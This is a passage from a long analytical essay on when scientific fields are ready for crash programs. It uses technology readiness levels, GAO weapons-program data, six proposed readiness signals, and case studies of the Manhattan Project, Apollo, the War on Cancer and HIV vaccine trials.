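|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated an application, which is still speculative |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work |
| 4 | Tested a rough version of the components in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tested a better version under realistic conditions |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype that deals with the critical problems of scaling up |
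| 7 | Demonstrated a full prototype where the system will actually operate |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the actual system |
| 9 | Used the system successfully on a real mission |

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* uses the fuel cell as an example. When somebody has just learned that hydrogen and oxygen can combine to generate electricity, and suggests building a machine to do it, the idea is at level 1. The fuel cells on the space shuttle were at level 9. If an engineer then proposes a major improvement, the new idea starts at level 1, while the old design stays at 9. Moving up the levels often takes years. The saw-toothed engine edges that make some airliners quieter took seven years, which a NASA manager described as "almost meteoric".

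In *Best Practices* (1999), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, used this scale to study why weapons cost so much and arrive so late. Its staff asked the managers of 23 technologies, at six successful companies and five Pentagon weapon programs, what level each technology had reached when it went into a product. Programs whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch were meeting their targets for cost, schedule and performance. Pentagon programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant overruns and delays. One antitank weapon's key technologies were only at levels 2 and 3 when development began, and the program's cost grew by 88 percent and its schedule by 62 percent.

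Larger samples showed the same pattern. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), which covered 52 programs, research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9 percent in programs that began with immature technologies and 4.8 percent in those that began with mature ones. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reviewed 62 programs and found cost increases of 32.3 percent for those with immature technologies and 2.6 percent for those with mature ones. Only 16 percent of the programs in the 2007 review had fully mature technologies when development started.

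The Pentagon still starts many programs early. Its fast-track route is supposed to take no more than five years, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies at the time. Some of these technologies had not even reached level 3, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Nine programs that entered with several immature technologies had made only limited progress in maturing them, so a fast schedule did not by itself make the technologies develop quickly.

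The evidence has several weaknesses, though. The managers in the 1999 study rated their technologies after the fact, and a manager whose program had gone badly might remember its technology as less mature. Programs that begin with untried technologies are probably also more ambitious, which would raise their costs anyway. McKeon (2012), in *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems*, followed eight large programs through GAO's annual reports and concluded that readiness levels were not a good indicator of program performance. Six of the eight had declared their technologies mature and then had significant delays and overruns. This is consistent with GAO's averages if mature technology removes one cause of trouble but leaves others, such as poor management, unstable designs and difficult software.

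The main problem with applying GAO's findings to a crash program is that GAO measured how much more programs cost than their managers had promised, which doesn't show that waiting would have produced the weapons sooner. Some of the companies GAO used as models waited a long time. Ford spent ten years maturing its voice controls before putting them in a car, and Hughes put off a satellite for over a decade until its solar cells were ready. A government in an emergency might accept an 88 percent overrun to avoid a wait like that.

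The scale also begins at a point that some fields have not reached. A technology enters level 1 when researchers have observed and reported the basic principles behind it. If a field still lacks the idea researchers need to know which principles to look for, it has no level, and the scale can't be used to estimate how long it will take to reach level 1.

### Six readiness signals

These tests overlap enough to yield six signs that a field is ready for a crash program. At least one test supports each sign, and someone outside the field can check each sign without relying only on the word of people who want the money.

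1. **An agreed goal with a trustworthy test.** This comes from Sarewitz and Nelson's demand for uncontroversial criteria, and from the clear "what" that Mohsin asks of a moonshot. To check it, ask researchers from rival groups, separately, to write down what result would count as success. If their answers match, look for cases in which something passed the proposed test and then failed in real use.

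2. **Known cause and effect.** Sarewitz and Nelson's cause-and-effect rule supports this, as does the part of the finalization thesis that survived its critics. Researchers who understand the causes should be able to predict what will happen when they change something. An outsider can ask them to record their predictions before a new set of experiments and compare them with the results. Explanations that people offer only afterwards count for much less.

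3. **A working small-scale core.** Sarewitz and Nelson asked for a core that already exists, and GAO's figures suggest what happens without one. The best check is to have a second laboratory build the thing from written instructions. GAO recommended level 7 before the Pentagon commits to making a weapon, but a crash program can start lower, because it exists partly to pay for the climb. NASA's aeronautics researchers generally move an idea from fundamental research into larger systems at level 3 or 4, which seems a reasonable minimum.

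4. **Separable remaining tasks.** Polanyi's peas and jigsaw are the source here, along with the limits on serial work. The program's planners should be able to produce a list of tasks showing which ones have to wait for others. The outsider can then add up the longest chain, and ask whether two teams that never spoke could each finish a task and fit the results together.

5. **Progress that rises with effort.** Weinberg was impressed by molecular biology's monthly successes, and Polanyi wanted money to follow the growing points. Neither of them measured whether extra money had caused the progress, so this signal has the thinnest support. The obvious check is to plot scores on the agreed test against spending or staff over several years. Counting papers won't do, because more researchers will publish more papers whether or not they are getting closer to the goal. Mohsin also describes a 2025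 preprint by Davis and colleagues, who used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to look for signs of approaching breakthroughs.

6. **Enough skilled people.** Weinberg's question about competence and the structural criteria of Bromley's committee both point to this. An outsider can count the people who have already done work of the kind the program needs, compare that number with the posts in the plan, and find out how long it takes to train someone new. It is also worth asking what the likely recruits are doing now, in case the program would take them away from the search for a missing idea.

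Adding up a field's scores on a list like this can give the wrong answer about readiness, though Bromley recommended something similar for setting priorities, with a score from 1 to 10 on each of six questions. Suppose one field scores 9 on five of the signals and 1 on having a trustworthy test, while another scores 6 on all six. The first has the higher total, 46 against 36, but a program there could spend billions without anyone being able to tell whether it was succeeding.

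Almudi and her colleagues avoid this in their version of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules by setting a field's overall score to zero if it scores zero on any rule. Ranking fields by their weakest score has the same effect. By that method the second field ranks higher, because its weakest score is 6 and the first field's is 1.

A strict veto would have ruled out Volta, however, so it makes more sense to treat a very low score as a reason to expect failure than as proof of it. The reason for the low score also matters, because a funder can fix a shortage of trained people with fellowships over a few years but can't produce a missing explanation on demand.

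## What was already known when the Manhattan Project and Apollo were scaled up?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both reached their goals, so both should score well on a useful set of readiness signals. For the test to be fair, the scores must be based only on what people knew when the government committed the large sums.

### How the bomb became a list of tasks

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of practical energy from the atom as "moonshine". Physicists were then firing positively charged particles at atomic nuclei, which are also positive and repel them, and only about one shot in a million hit a nucleus. A government that wanted atomic energy could have paid for larger machines, but the breakthrough came from using neutrons, which have no charge. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010), Enrico Fermi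 began bombarding elements with neutrons in 1934. He split uranium without realizing it. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons had broken uranium nuclei into two roughly equal pieces.

Fission, the splitting of a nucleus, releases energy and spare neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. But nobody could yet write a plan for a bomb. Uranium comes in several isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in weight, and physicists didn't know which one was splitting. In March 1940 researchers at Columbia and Minnesota showed that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb needed fast neutrons, because a reaction driven by slow neutrons would blow the metal apart before much of it had fissioned. As late as May 1941, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences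 discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, and it did not expect a bomb before 1945.

A British group, the MAUD Committee, supplied the missing estimate that summer. Using calculations by the refugee physicists Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, it concluded that fast neutrons would sustain a chain reaction in purified uranium-235, that about ten kilograms would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. It also recommended a method of purifying the uranium. These findings were specific enough for planners to start listing what to build. An American committee checked the figures in November 1941 and put the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, between 2 and 100 kilograms. Even 100 kilograms of uranium would fit in a large bomber.

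The table sets the main discoveries beside the main decisions, mostly from Gosling's account.

| Date | What researchers found | What officials decided |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Uranium nuclei can split | – |
| February 1940 | – | First federal money: $6,000 |
| March 1940 | Slow neutrons split uranium-235 | – |
| February to May 1941 | Plutonium exists, and fissions more readily than uranium-235 | – |
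| July 1941 | MAUD estimate of about 10 kg for a bomb | – |
| October 1941 | – | President Roosevelt allows research and development, but not production |
| November 1941 | American estimate of 2 to 100 kg | – |
| January 1942 | – | Roosevelt approves going ahead |
| May 1942 | – | Advisers recommend production planning for four methods at once |
| November 1942 | – | Army and scientific leaders send three methods straight to full scale |
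| December 1, 1942 | – | The Army tells the chemical company DuPont to start on the plutonium plant |
| December 2, 1942 | First self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | – |
| December 28, 1942 | – | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, at an estimated $500 million |
| Summer 1944 | Reactor-made plutonium will not work in the planned bomb | The laboratory turns to another design |

The Army ordered the plutonium plant a day before anyone had shown that a chain reaction was possible. DuPont had pointed out that nobody knew whether the reaction would work, and it thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Los Alamos Science (1983) dates the decision to pursue large-scale production even earlier, to December 6, 1941, less than ten months after the discovery of plutonium. In April 1943, after the Los Alamos laboratory opened to design the bomb, physicists still lacked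 basic measurements, such as how many neutrons a fast fission releases.

Even so, the government raised its commitment in steps, from $6,000 in early 1940 to $400,000 for one laboratory in December 1941, then to a proposed budget of more than $80 million for 1943, and finally to $500 million. Most of the discoveries in the table's first three years came from university laboratories that relied mainly on private foundations. Spending also lagged well behind these commitments. Stan Norris, a biographer of the project's commander, posted the Army's monthly figures under an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. They total $16 million for 1942 and $2.19 billion through 1946, so more than 99 percent of the Army's money was spent after the Chicago experiment. If the Chicago pile of uranium and graphite had failed, the Army could still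 have canceled the plutonium plant at little cost.

### What two billion dollars bought

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) divides the total by site. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army enriched uranium, took 63 percent, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 21 percent. Los Alamos took only 4 percent, about the same as all the research and development elsewhere. Nearly three-quarters of the money was listed as spending on "plant", which probably means construction and large one-off purchases, and the rest went on operations. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the country spent more than the project's total on small arms during the war, excluding ammunition.

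The workforce was divided in much the same way. It peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, of whom a couple of thousand at most were at Los Alamos and its related sites. So many construction workers quit or lost their jobs that the project employed about 485,000 people in total by the end of the war, by Wellerstein's estimate. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month.

Wellerstein thinks these figures show that people remember the project wrongly. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), he objects to the constant calls for a new one, whether for cancer, fusion power or nutritional supplements (and, more recently, for AI). People who make these calls picture a scientific effort, but most of the work was engineering and construction, and the Army, industry and universities were all essential. He also thinks the secrecy makes the project a poor model. Officials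 kept Congress uninformed, the cost rose to about five times the $400 million that Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, had first guessed, and hardly anyone examined the shift from deterring Germany to bombing Japan.

He gives several reasons for the mistaken memory. The government could publish the physics after the war because it was already widely known, but it left the chemistry, metallurgy and plant designs out of the official account. Physicists racing to solve a puzzle also make a better story than the construction of very large buildings. He thinks Germany failed to get a bomb mainly because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production, and that its physicists' errors mattered much less.

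The spending figures support Wellerstein's account of what the money bought, but they are a poor guide to what was difficult. A physicist costs much less than a plant half a mile long, even when the program would fail without either. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. The figures are more useful as evidence of readiness, because by 1943 the Army had something specific to build, which it could not have had in 1939.

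### Several ways to enrich uranium

Building the plants was still a gamble, because nobody had separated uranium-235 in useful amounts. It is chemically identical to the far more common uranium-238 and only about 1 percent lighter, so every method had to exploit that small difference in weight:

- **Gaseous diffusion** pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often.
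- **Electromagnetic separation** sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- **Centrifuges** spin the gas, so that the lighter part collects near the center.
- **Thermal diffusion** puts liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter part gathers near the hot wall and rises.

Plutonium could be produced without separating isotopes, since a reactor makes it from ordinary uranium-238 and chemists can then extract it. In May 1942 Bush's advisers couldn't choose among gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, centrifuges and the plutonium reactor, so they recommended pursuing all four. The project dropped the centrifuge in November because vibration kept breaking the test machines. Groves, the general in charge, then took the remaining methods to full scale without building pilot plants.

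Gosling describes the trouble this caused. The electromagnetic plant needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. When the plant's first units started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets shorted out, and Groves shut the first unit down. The gaseous diffusion plant, the most expensive in the project, was going up while no one could make a good enough barrier for it. The barrier needed millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and had to resist a corrosive gas. These were severe engineering bottlenecks, but everyone knew what the barrier had to do and could test whether a sample did it.

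Bush's advisers passed over thermal diffusion early, judging it too slow, and only the Navy kept supporting Philip Abelson's work on it, outside Groves's project. In April 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed the electromagnetic plant. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation at Oak Ridge. Abelson's own plant had 100 columns. By 1945 the enrichment methods were working in sequence, each enriching the uranium a little further.

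Scherer's formula for parallel paths treats each approach as a separate success or failure. At Oak Ridge, the methods all disappointed on their own but succeeded when combined, so the parallel work was worth more than the formula would suggest. Central direction deserves only part of the credit, because the project's leaders had turned down thermal diffusion, which survived because the Navy funded it from a budget they did not control.

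### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos planned to use a simple gun mechanism for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of metal into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. The pieces have to meet before a stray neutron starts the reaction, or the metal melts and the bomb fizzles. Some nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, so the gun could work only if this happened rarely.

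The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium-239 left in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium-240, increasing the risk that a bomb would detonate prematurely. In the spring and summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè measured reactor-made plutonium and found spontaneous fission rates five times higher than his colleagues expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). No gun could bring pieces of this plutonium together fast enough to prevent premature detonation. On July 17, Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun, which meant that no existing bomb design could use the plutonium Hanford was about to produce.

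The alternative was implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it becomes critical. Richard Tolman had proposed this as early as 1942, but *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) reports that his colleagues showed little interest. According to the Department of Energy's online history, Seth Neddermeyer then ran small, low-priority tests and had trouble making the squeeze symmetrical. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested a much faster compression, which would be more even and need less plutonium. Oppenheimer then assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to the problem.

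Oppenheimer's laboratory was still far from an implosion weapon in mid-1944. Each explosive charge produces a blast that spreads outward, and nobody knew how to combine many blasts into a single inward-moving wave or set off all the charges at the same instant. Oppenheimer considered resigning that spring, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb*, but he reorganized the laboratory in July instead. One new division, under Robert Bacher, experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, and Kistiakowsky's division developed the explosives. Hans Bethe's theorists continued their calculations. The team exploded the first plutonium device on July 16, 1945, a day short of a year after abandoning the gun design.

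Implosion is the Manhattan Project's best evidence that a crash program can remove a conceptual bottleneck. Los Alamos needed new ideas and got them from von Neumann and from the British physicist James Tuck, who suggested explosive lenses, which focus a blast roughly as a glass lens focuses light. A program with fewer exceptional people, or one that had forbidden Neddermeyer's unpromising tests, might not have recovered.

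By July 1944 the idea of implosion was two years old. The remaining goal, to squeeze the plutonium evenly and all at once, was definite enough for Oppenheimer to divide the work among his divisions within weeks. Researchers could also test implosions on ordinary metals and measure how uneven the results were, without waiting for plutonium. The obstacle was not purely an engineering bottleneck, but it was closer to one than to the question that faced Hahn and Strassmann, who were not looking for fission when they found it.

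The program could also have produced a bomb if implosion had failed. On August 7, 1944, Groves promised the Army's chief of staff a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, but an implosion weapon only if experiments succeeded. Without implosion, the $390 million spent at Hanford would have contributed nothing to the war, but the United States would still have had one uranium bomb that summer and perhaps another one or two by the end of the year.

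### What NASA could already do in 1961

President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and on May 25 he asked Congress to commit to a landing by the end of the decade. NASA could answer quickly because it had considered plans for a crewed landing as early as 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. When Kennedy addressed Congress, the only American who had been to space was Alan Shepard, whose flight had lasted about fifteen minutes.

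Apollo's rockets were further along. According to another NASA history, the Pentagon authorized the first Saturn rocket in 1958, and planners chose the propellants for its upper stages in late 1959. In 1955, the Air Force had asked for an engine with a million pounds of thrust. This became the F-1, five of which later lifted the Saturn V off the ground. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) reports that the contractor Rocketdyne test-fired a full-size F-1 thrust chamber on April 6, 1961, seven weeks before Kennedy's speech, and that its thrust peaked at 1.64 million pounds. One executive called the F-1 "a big dumb engine", and its engineers had deliberately kept the design conventional, with familiar fuels.

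Kennedy committed the country to the Moon before NASA had decided how to get there. The simplest plan was to land an entire spacecraft and fly it straight home, which would have needed a rocket much larger than the Saturn V. Wernher von Braun's team, which was building the Saturns, preferred to launch the parts on two rockets and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and back. Since the lander wouldn't need to carry the heat shield or the fuel for the journey home, one Saturn V could launch everything.

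Many at NASA thought John Houbolt's plan for a rendezvous in lunar orbit was reckless, because astronauts who failed to rendezvous would die a quarter of a million miles from help. Nobody had yet docked two spacecraft, even in Earth orbit. Von Braun endorsed the plan in June 1962, and NASA announced the choice in July, more than a year after Kennedy's speech. The decision was hard, but it didn't require a conceptual breakthrough. Engineers could list the options, calculate the weights and practice the maneuver near Earth first, as the Gemini crews did in 1965 and 1966.

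### Curing an engine without a theory

The F-1 engine came much closer to lacking a necessary idea. Its injector sprayed fuel and liquid oxygen through thousands of small holes into the thrust chamber. If they burned unevenly, pressure waves could build up and destroy the engine within moments. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that combustion became unstable on its own in 20 of 44 early tests of full-size injectors. Enlarging a design that worked in a smaller engine did not help. In early 1961 Donald Hornig, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, reportedly said the engine might be too big to work.

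On June 28, 1962, instability destroyed a complete F-1 engine, and it destroyed two more within months. In a memo that November, von Braun wrote that after ten years of research nobody adequately understood the process. Designers had no reliable rules, so they worked by trial and error, and a fix for one engine usually didn't carry over to the next. In January 1963 the head of NASA's human spaceflight office, Brainerd Holmes, asked whether it was time to start a backup. The engineers persuaded him that a second project would only take effort away from the first.

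Rocketdyne and NASA had already started a program, Project First, in October 1962 to fix the F-1 engine's instability. The project accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale F-1 tests. Engineers tried 14 basic patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, the copper partitions that divide the injector's face. Over 90 percent of the tests went to one pattern and its variants, so the engineers mostly improved one design step by step and explored few alternatives in parallel.

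The engineers' best tool was a small bomb, which they set off inside the running chamber to time how long the disturbance lasted. Waiting for instability to occur by chance would have taken hundreds of firings. In early tests, instability that began on its own had lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds, while the successful design recovered from the bomb in under 100 milliseconds. Much of the improvement came from small changes, such as wider fuel holes and different spray angles. University researchers contributed useful theory but could not fully explain the instability. NASA approved the injector for flight in January 1965, and two years later a Rocketdyne executive said that the causes were "still not completely understood".

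The F-1 is therefore a counterexample to the rule that a program must know cause and effect before it scales up. The engineers managed without a theory because they had a quick, repeatable test that a flawed design was unlikely to pass, and because a failed trial destroyed an engine on a test stand but killed no one. They also needed to fix only this engine, and von Braun's complaint shows that they could expect to reuse little of the solution.

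Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and employed roughly 400,000 people at its peak. The Planetary Society notes that spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and says this early funding helped NASA solve the hard problems in time. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, compared with roughly $105 billion projected for NASA's current Artemis program up to its own first landing. Apollo cost more partly because it was rushed, but also because Artemis could build on what Apollo had taught NASA.

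### How the two programs score

The most reasonable start date for the bomb program is December 28, 1942, when Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, although the program did not begin on any single day. For Apollo, the date is May 25, 1961. The marks below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Signal | Manhattan Project, December 1942 | Apollo, May 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal with a trustworthy test | Strong: a bomb explodes or it doesn't | Strong: astronauts land and return, or they don't |
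| Known cause and effect | Strong on fission, partial on how much material a bomb needs | Strong on flight paths, weak on combustion in large engines |
| Working small-scale core | Partial: a half-watt chain reaction and tiny samples of bomb material | Partial: one short American spaceflight and brief firings of a full-size thrust chamber |
| Separable remaining tasks | Strong: separate teams could build each plant and design the bomb | Strong once NASA chose a route, partial before that |
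| Progress that rises with effort | Unclear: less than two years of serious funding | Partial: two years of funding took the F-1 from a brief ignition to full thrust |
| Enough skilled people | Strong in physics, partial in the building trades | Partial: an experienced missile industry that had to grow fast |

Both programs score highest on the trustworthy test. Their partial marks for a working core are harder to judge, because no one can test a small atomic bomb first. A piece of uranium below the critical mass doesn't explode at all. Physicists had to trust their calculations of how a full-size bomb would behave, so known cause and effect mattered more for the bomb than for the F-1.

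Neither program offers much support for treating progress that rises with effort as a sign that a field is ready. Their leaders had so little history that they could hardly have used this sign, and they went ahead anyway.

The bomb would have scored much lower a few years earlier. When Roosevelt first heard about uranium in October 1939, physicists did not know which isotope fissioned, whether fast neutrons would work, or how much material a bomb would need. The goal was just as clear and the physicists just as able, but the bomb would have scored poorly on cause and effect, a working core and separable tasks. Fermi thought at the time that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Half a billion dollars that autumn would have bought a lot of uranium and graphite, and perhaps an earlier chain reaction, but no one would have known which plants to order.

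## Why did money speed a COVID-19 vaccine but not an HIV vaccine or a cure for cancer?

In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, the philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies took out full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning behind Apollo. In 1971 Nixon asked for the same concentrated effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon.

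Farber had some reason for confidence. As the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* recounts, he had produced remissions in children with leukemia using compounds that counteract folic acid. Congress directed $3 million to chemotherapy in 1954, and three years later almost half of the National Cancer Institute's budget went to testing thousands of chemicals. The testers had no theory of cancer to guide them, but they could see whether a tumor shrank. By the 1980s researchers had about thirty drugs, which helped children most, but not the complete cure that Kenneth Endicott, the testing program's first director, had called "almost sure to follow".

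Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, said an all-out effort to cure cancer at that time would be like trying to "land a man on the moon without knowing ...". Researchers had theories about viruses, radiation, industrial chemicals and even emotional stress, but did not know what turns a normal cell into a cancerous one.

Lasker also wanted a separate cancer agency that would report directly to the President, as NASA did. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and many university scientists fought the idea, and the National Cancer Act of December 1971 was a compromise. It made $1.59 billion available over three years and let the cancer institute send its budget requests straight to the White House, but kept the institute inside the NIH. The new money barely kept up with the inflation of the 1970s. The War on Cancer was promoted in the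 language of a crash program but had much less money and central control than one, so its failure to produce a cure is only weak evidence about what a real crash program would have done.

Some of the Act's backers shared Spiegelman's view of the science. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the Senate's advisory panel, recalled in 1995 that nobody had known what cancer was and that there was no hope of a cure without basic research first. *Mission Possible?*, from the New York cancer center Memorial Sloan Kettering, quotes him in its defense of the Act. Several people close to the center had helped write it.

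### The search for a human cancer virus

One part of the cancer effort, the Special Virus Cancer Program, was much closer to a crash program. It began in 1964 as a search for viruses that cause leukemia, and the National Cancer Institute later widened it to other cancers. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, traces the idea to 1953, when Ludwik Gross showed that cell-free extracts from leukemic mice could cause cancer in other animals. Researchers soon found more tumor viruses in animals. If similar viruses caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent those cancers.

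Carl Baker directed the institute when Nixon signed the Act, so he was writing about his own work. He describes a central planning method called the Convergence Technique, in which staff set out the goals and the resources needed, then contracted laboratories to do the parts. Before that, most virus researchers had worked on grants for projects they chose themselves. The planners solved some practical problems this way. Laboratories had been working with mislabeled cells and contaminated cultures, and the program supplied standardized ones.

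Congress added $1 million for the subject in 1958. By the early 1970s the program was spending about $50 million a year.

Baker's planners could write a task list despite the field's conceptual bottleneck because they assumed an answer to the open question. Nearly every task depended on the premise that viruses like those in mice caused a large share of human cancers. If that was false, extra contractors could not help. The plan resembled the earlier example of ten teams relying on one premise, except that this premise was partly true. Infections cause roughly one in eight cancers worldwide, but the main viruses responsible, including human papillomavirus and hepatitis B, are mostly unlike the leukemia viruses that the program concentrated on. Vaccines against papillomavirus and hepatitis B now prevent many cervical and liver cancers, and they came mainly from work outside the program.

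Other scientists complained that the program's contracts went to too small a group of scientists. A committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder examined the program for a year and reported in 1974. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, the committee recommended continuing to support the program, but drastically changing its administration, moving most of the research to grants and spreading the work among more scientists.

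James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, later called the program's reputation for failure an "unfair public misconception". He was thinking of oncogenes, genes that can drive a cell to become cancerous. In 1976 Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had a close relative in the DNA of healthy birds. The virus had picked up the gene from its host. This finding gave cancer research much of the idea it had been missing, that damage to a cell's own genes could cause cancer without any virus. Research on tumor viruses therefore helped explain most human cancers, even though they arise without a virus.

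### Did the cancer money pay off later?

Defenders of the Act make a similar case for the whole effort. Craig Thompson, then the head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said the Act's funding produced the tools of cell and molecular biology that made later treatments possible. He said about a third of cancer patients now receive some form of immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumor. He also said doctors can now cure more than half of cases of metastatic melanoma, once among the deadliest cancers.

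According to the American Cancer Society (2026), the U.S. cancer death rate fell by 34 percent between its peak in 1991 and 2023, which means about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if the rate had stayed at its peak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that seven in ten patients now survive at least five years, up from half in the mid-1970s. The survival figure somewhat overstates the gain. It is counted from diagnosis, so unlike the death rate, it rises when doctors find tumors earlier, even if treatment does nothing.

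These gains came slowly. The death rate kept rising for twenty years after the Act, and cancer will still kill about 626,000 Americans in 2026. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, and of these only better treatment depended heavily on molecular biology. The defense is a convincing argument for funding basic research steadily, but it gives little support to Lasker and Farber's promise of a cure within a few years.

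The smoking figures also suggest that part of the cancer problem was ready for a large program in 1971. The US Surgeon General had already reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and governments knew how to tax them and restrict their advertising. Oxford University Press' *Cancer is no moonshot* (2016) argues that people have known for more than fifty years how to prevent many cancers yet still concentrate on finding and treating them. Critics of Lasker made the same complaint at the time. If the stated goal had been to reduce cancer deaths rather than to find a cure, planners would have had a much more useful list of tasks, with known causes and effects.

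### One virus, two results

Microbiologists Casadevall and Fang, who asked whether cancer research was ready for a moonshot, argue that crash programs have succeeded or failed mainly because of how well researchers understood the basic science. The builders of the atomic bomb knew about nuclear fission, and NASA had Newton's physics and German rocketry, but researchers in Nixon's war on cancer had no comparable understanding of the disease. They argue that each success drew on research that earlier generations had funded without knowing where it would lead.

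AIDS treatment is another of their successes. Doctors reported the first cases in 1981, researchers identified the virus, HIV, in 1983, and the first drug against it, AZT, reached patients in 1987. This speed depended on decades of research on retroviruses, the family HIV belongs to. AZT was a failed cancer drug from 1964. Baker argues that the virus program deserves some of the credit, and quotes the geneticist Stephen O'Brien, who said that its money had made it possible to recognize AIDS as a viral disease.

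Casadevall and Fang's AIDS example covers only the drugs, however. Over the same years, and often at the same institutions, researchers were also trying to make an HIV vaccine, and they still don't have one. A drug has to interfere with how the virus copies itself, which biologists already understood fairly well, but a vaccine has to teach the immune system to stop the virus, which hardly anyone's immune system does unaided. The basic science can therefore be ready for one goal and not for another, even when both concern the same virus.

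Officials expected an HIV vaccine to come quickly too. On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text that McGinnis (1984), a health official, sent to colleagues. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a briefing paper from the same day, stated more confidently that the discovery would lead to an effective vaccine. The science journalist Judith Randal expressed doubts in a column for MIT Technology Review.

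Read literally, Heckler's forecast was off by only about a year. The first human trial began in 1987, according to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*. Getting a candidate into people was an engineering task and took about as long as she expected, but she gave no date for finding one that worked, which was a different kind of problem.

In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland*, President Clinton (1997) recalled Kennedy's Moon speech and set a goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years. He said that whether scientists could make one was no longer in question and that "it is simply a question of when." He also announced a new vaccine research center at the NIH.

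Experts immediately disagreed about what was holding the work up. At a Boston conference a few weeks later, covered in *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997), David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate in charge of the American effort, said the problem was a lack of precise knowledge of the virus, not a lack of money. He had $150 million a year. Jonathan Mann of Harvard blamed complacency and defeatism. He agreed that nobody knew which immune responses would protect people, but many researchers thought that only large field trials would reveal them, and the NIH had canceled one three years earlier. Mann's argument was tested over the next quarter of a century.

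### A quarter of a century of trials

The table lists the main efficacy trials, in which researchers vaccinate thousands of people at risk and count infections. Most details of the last four trials come from *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development*.

| Trial | Began | Participants | Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 and VAX003 | 1998–1999 | About 8,000 in total, in North America, Europe and Thailand | A protein from HIV's surface | No protection |
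| STEP | 2004 | About 3,000, mostly in the Americas | HIV genes in a cold virus, aimed at T cells | No protection, and more infections in some men |
| RV144 | 2003 | 16,402 in Thailand | HIV genes in a canarypox virus, then a surface protein | 31.2% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702 | 2016 | 5,407 in South Africa | A version of the RV144 vaccine adapted to the local virus | No protection |
| Imbokodo | 2017 | 2,636 women in southern Africa | "Mosaic" genes built from many strains, in a different cold virus, plus a protein | 25.2% fewer infections, which could be chance |
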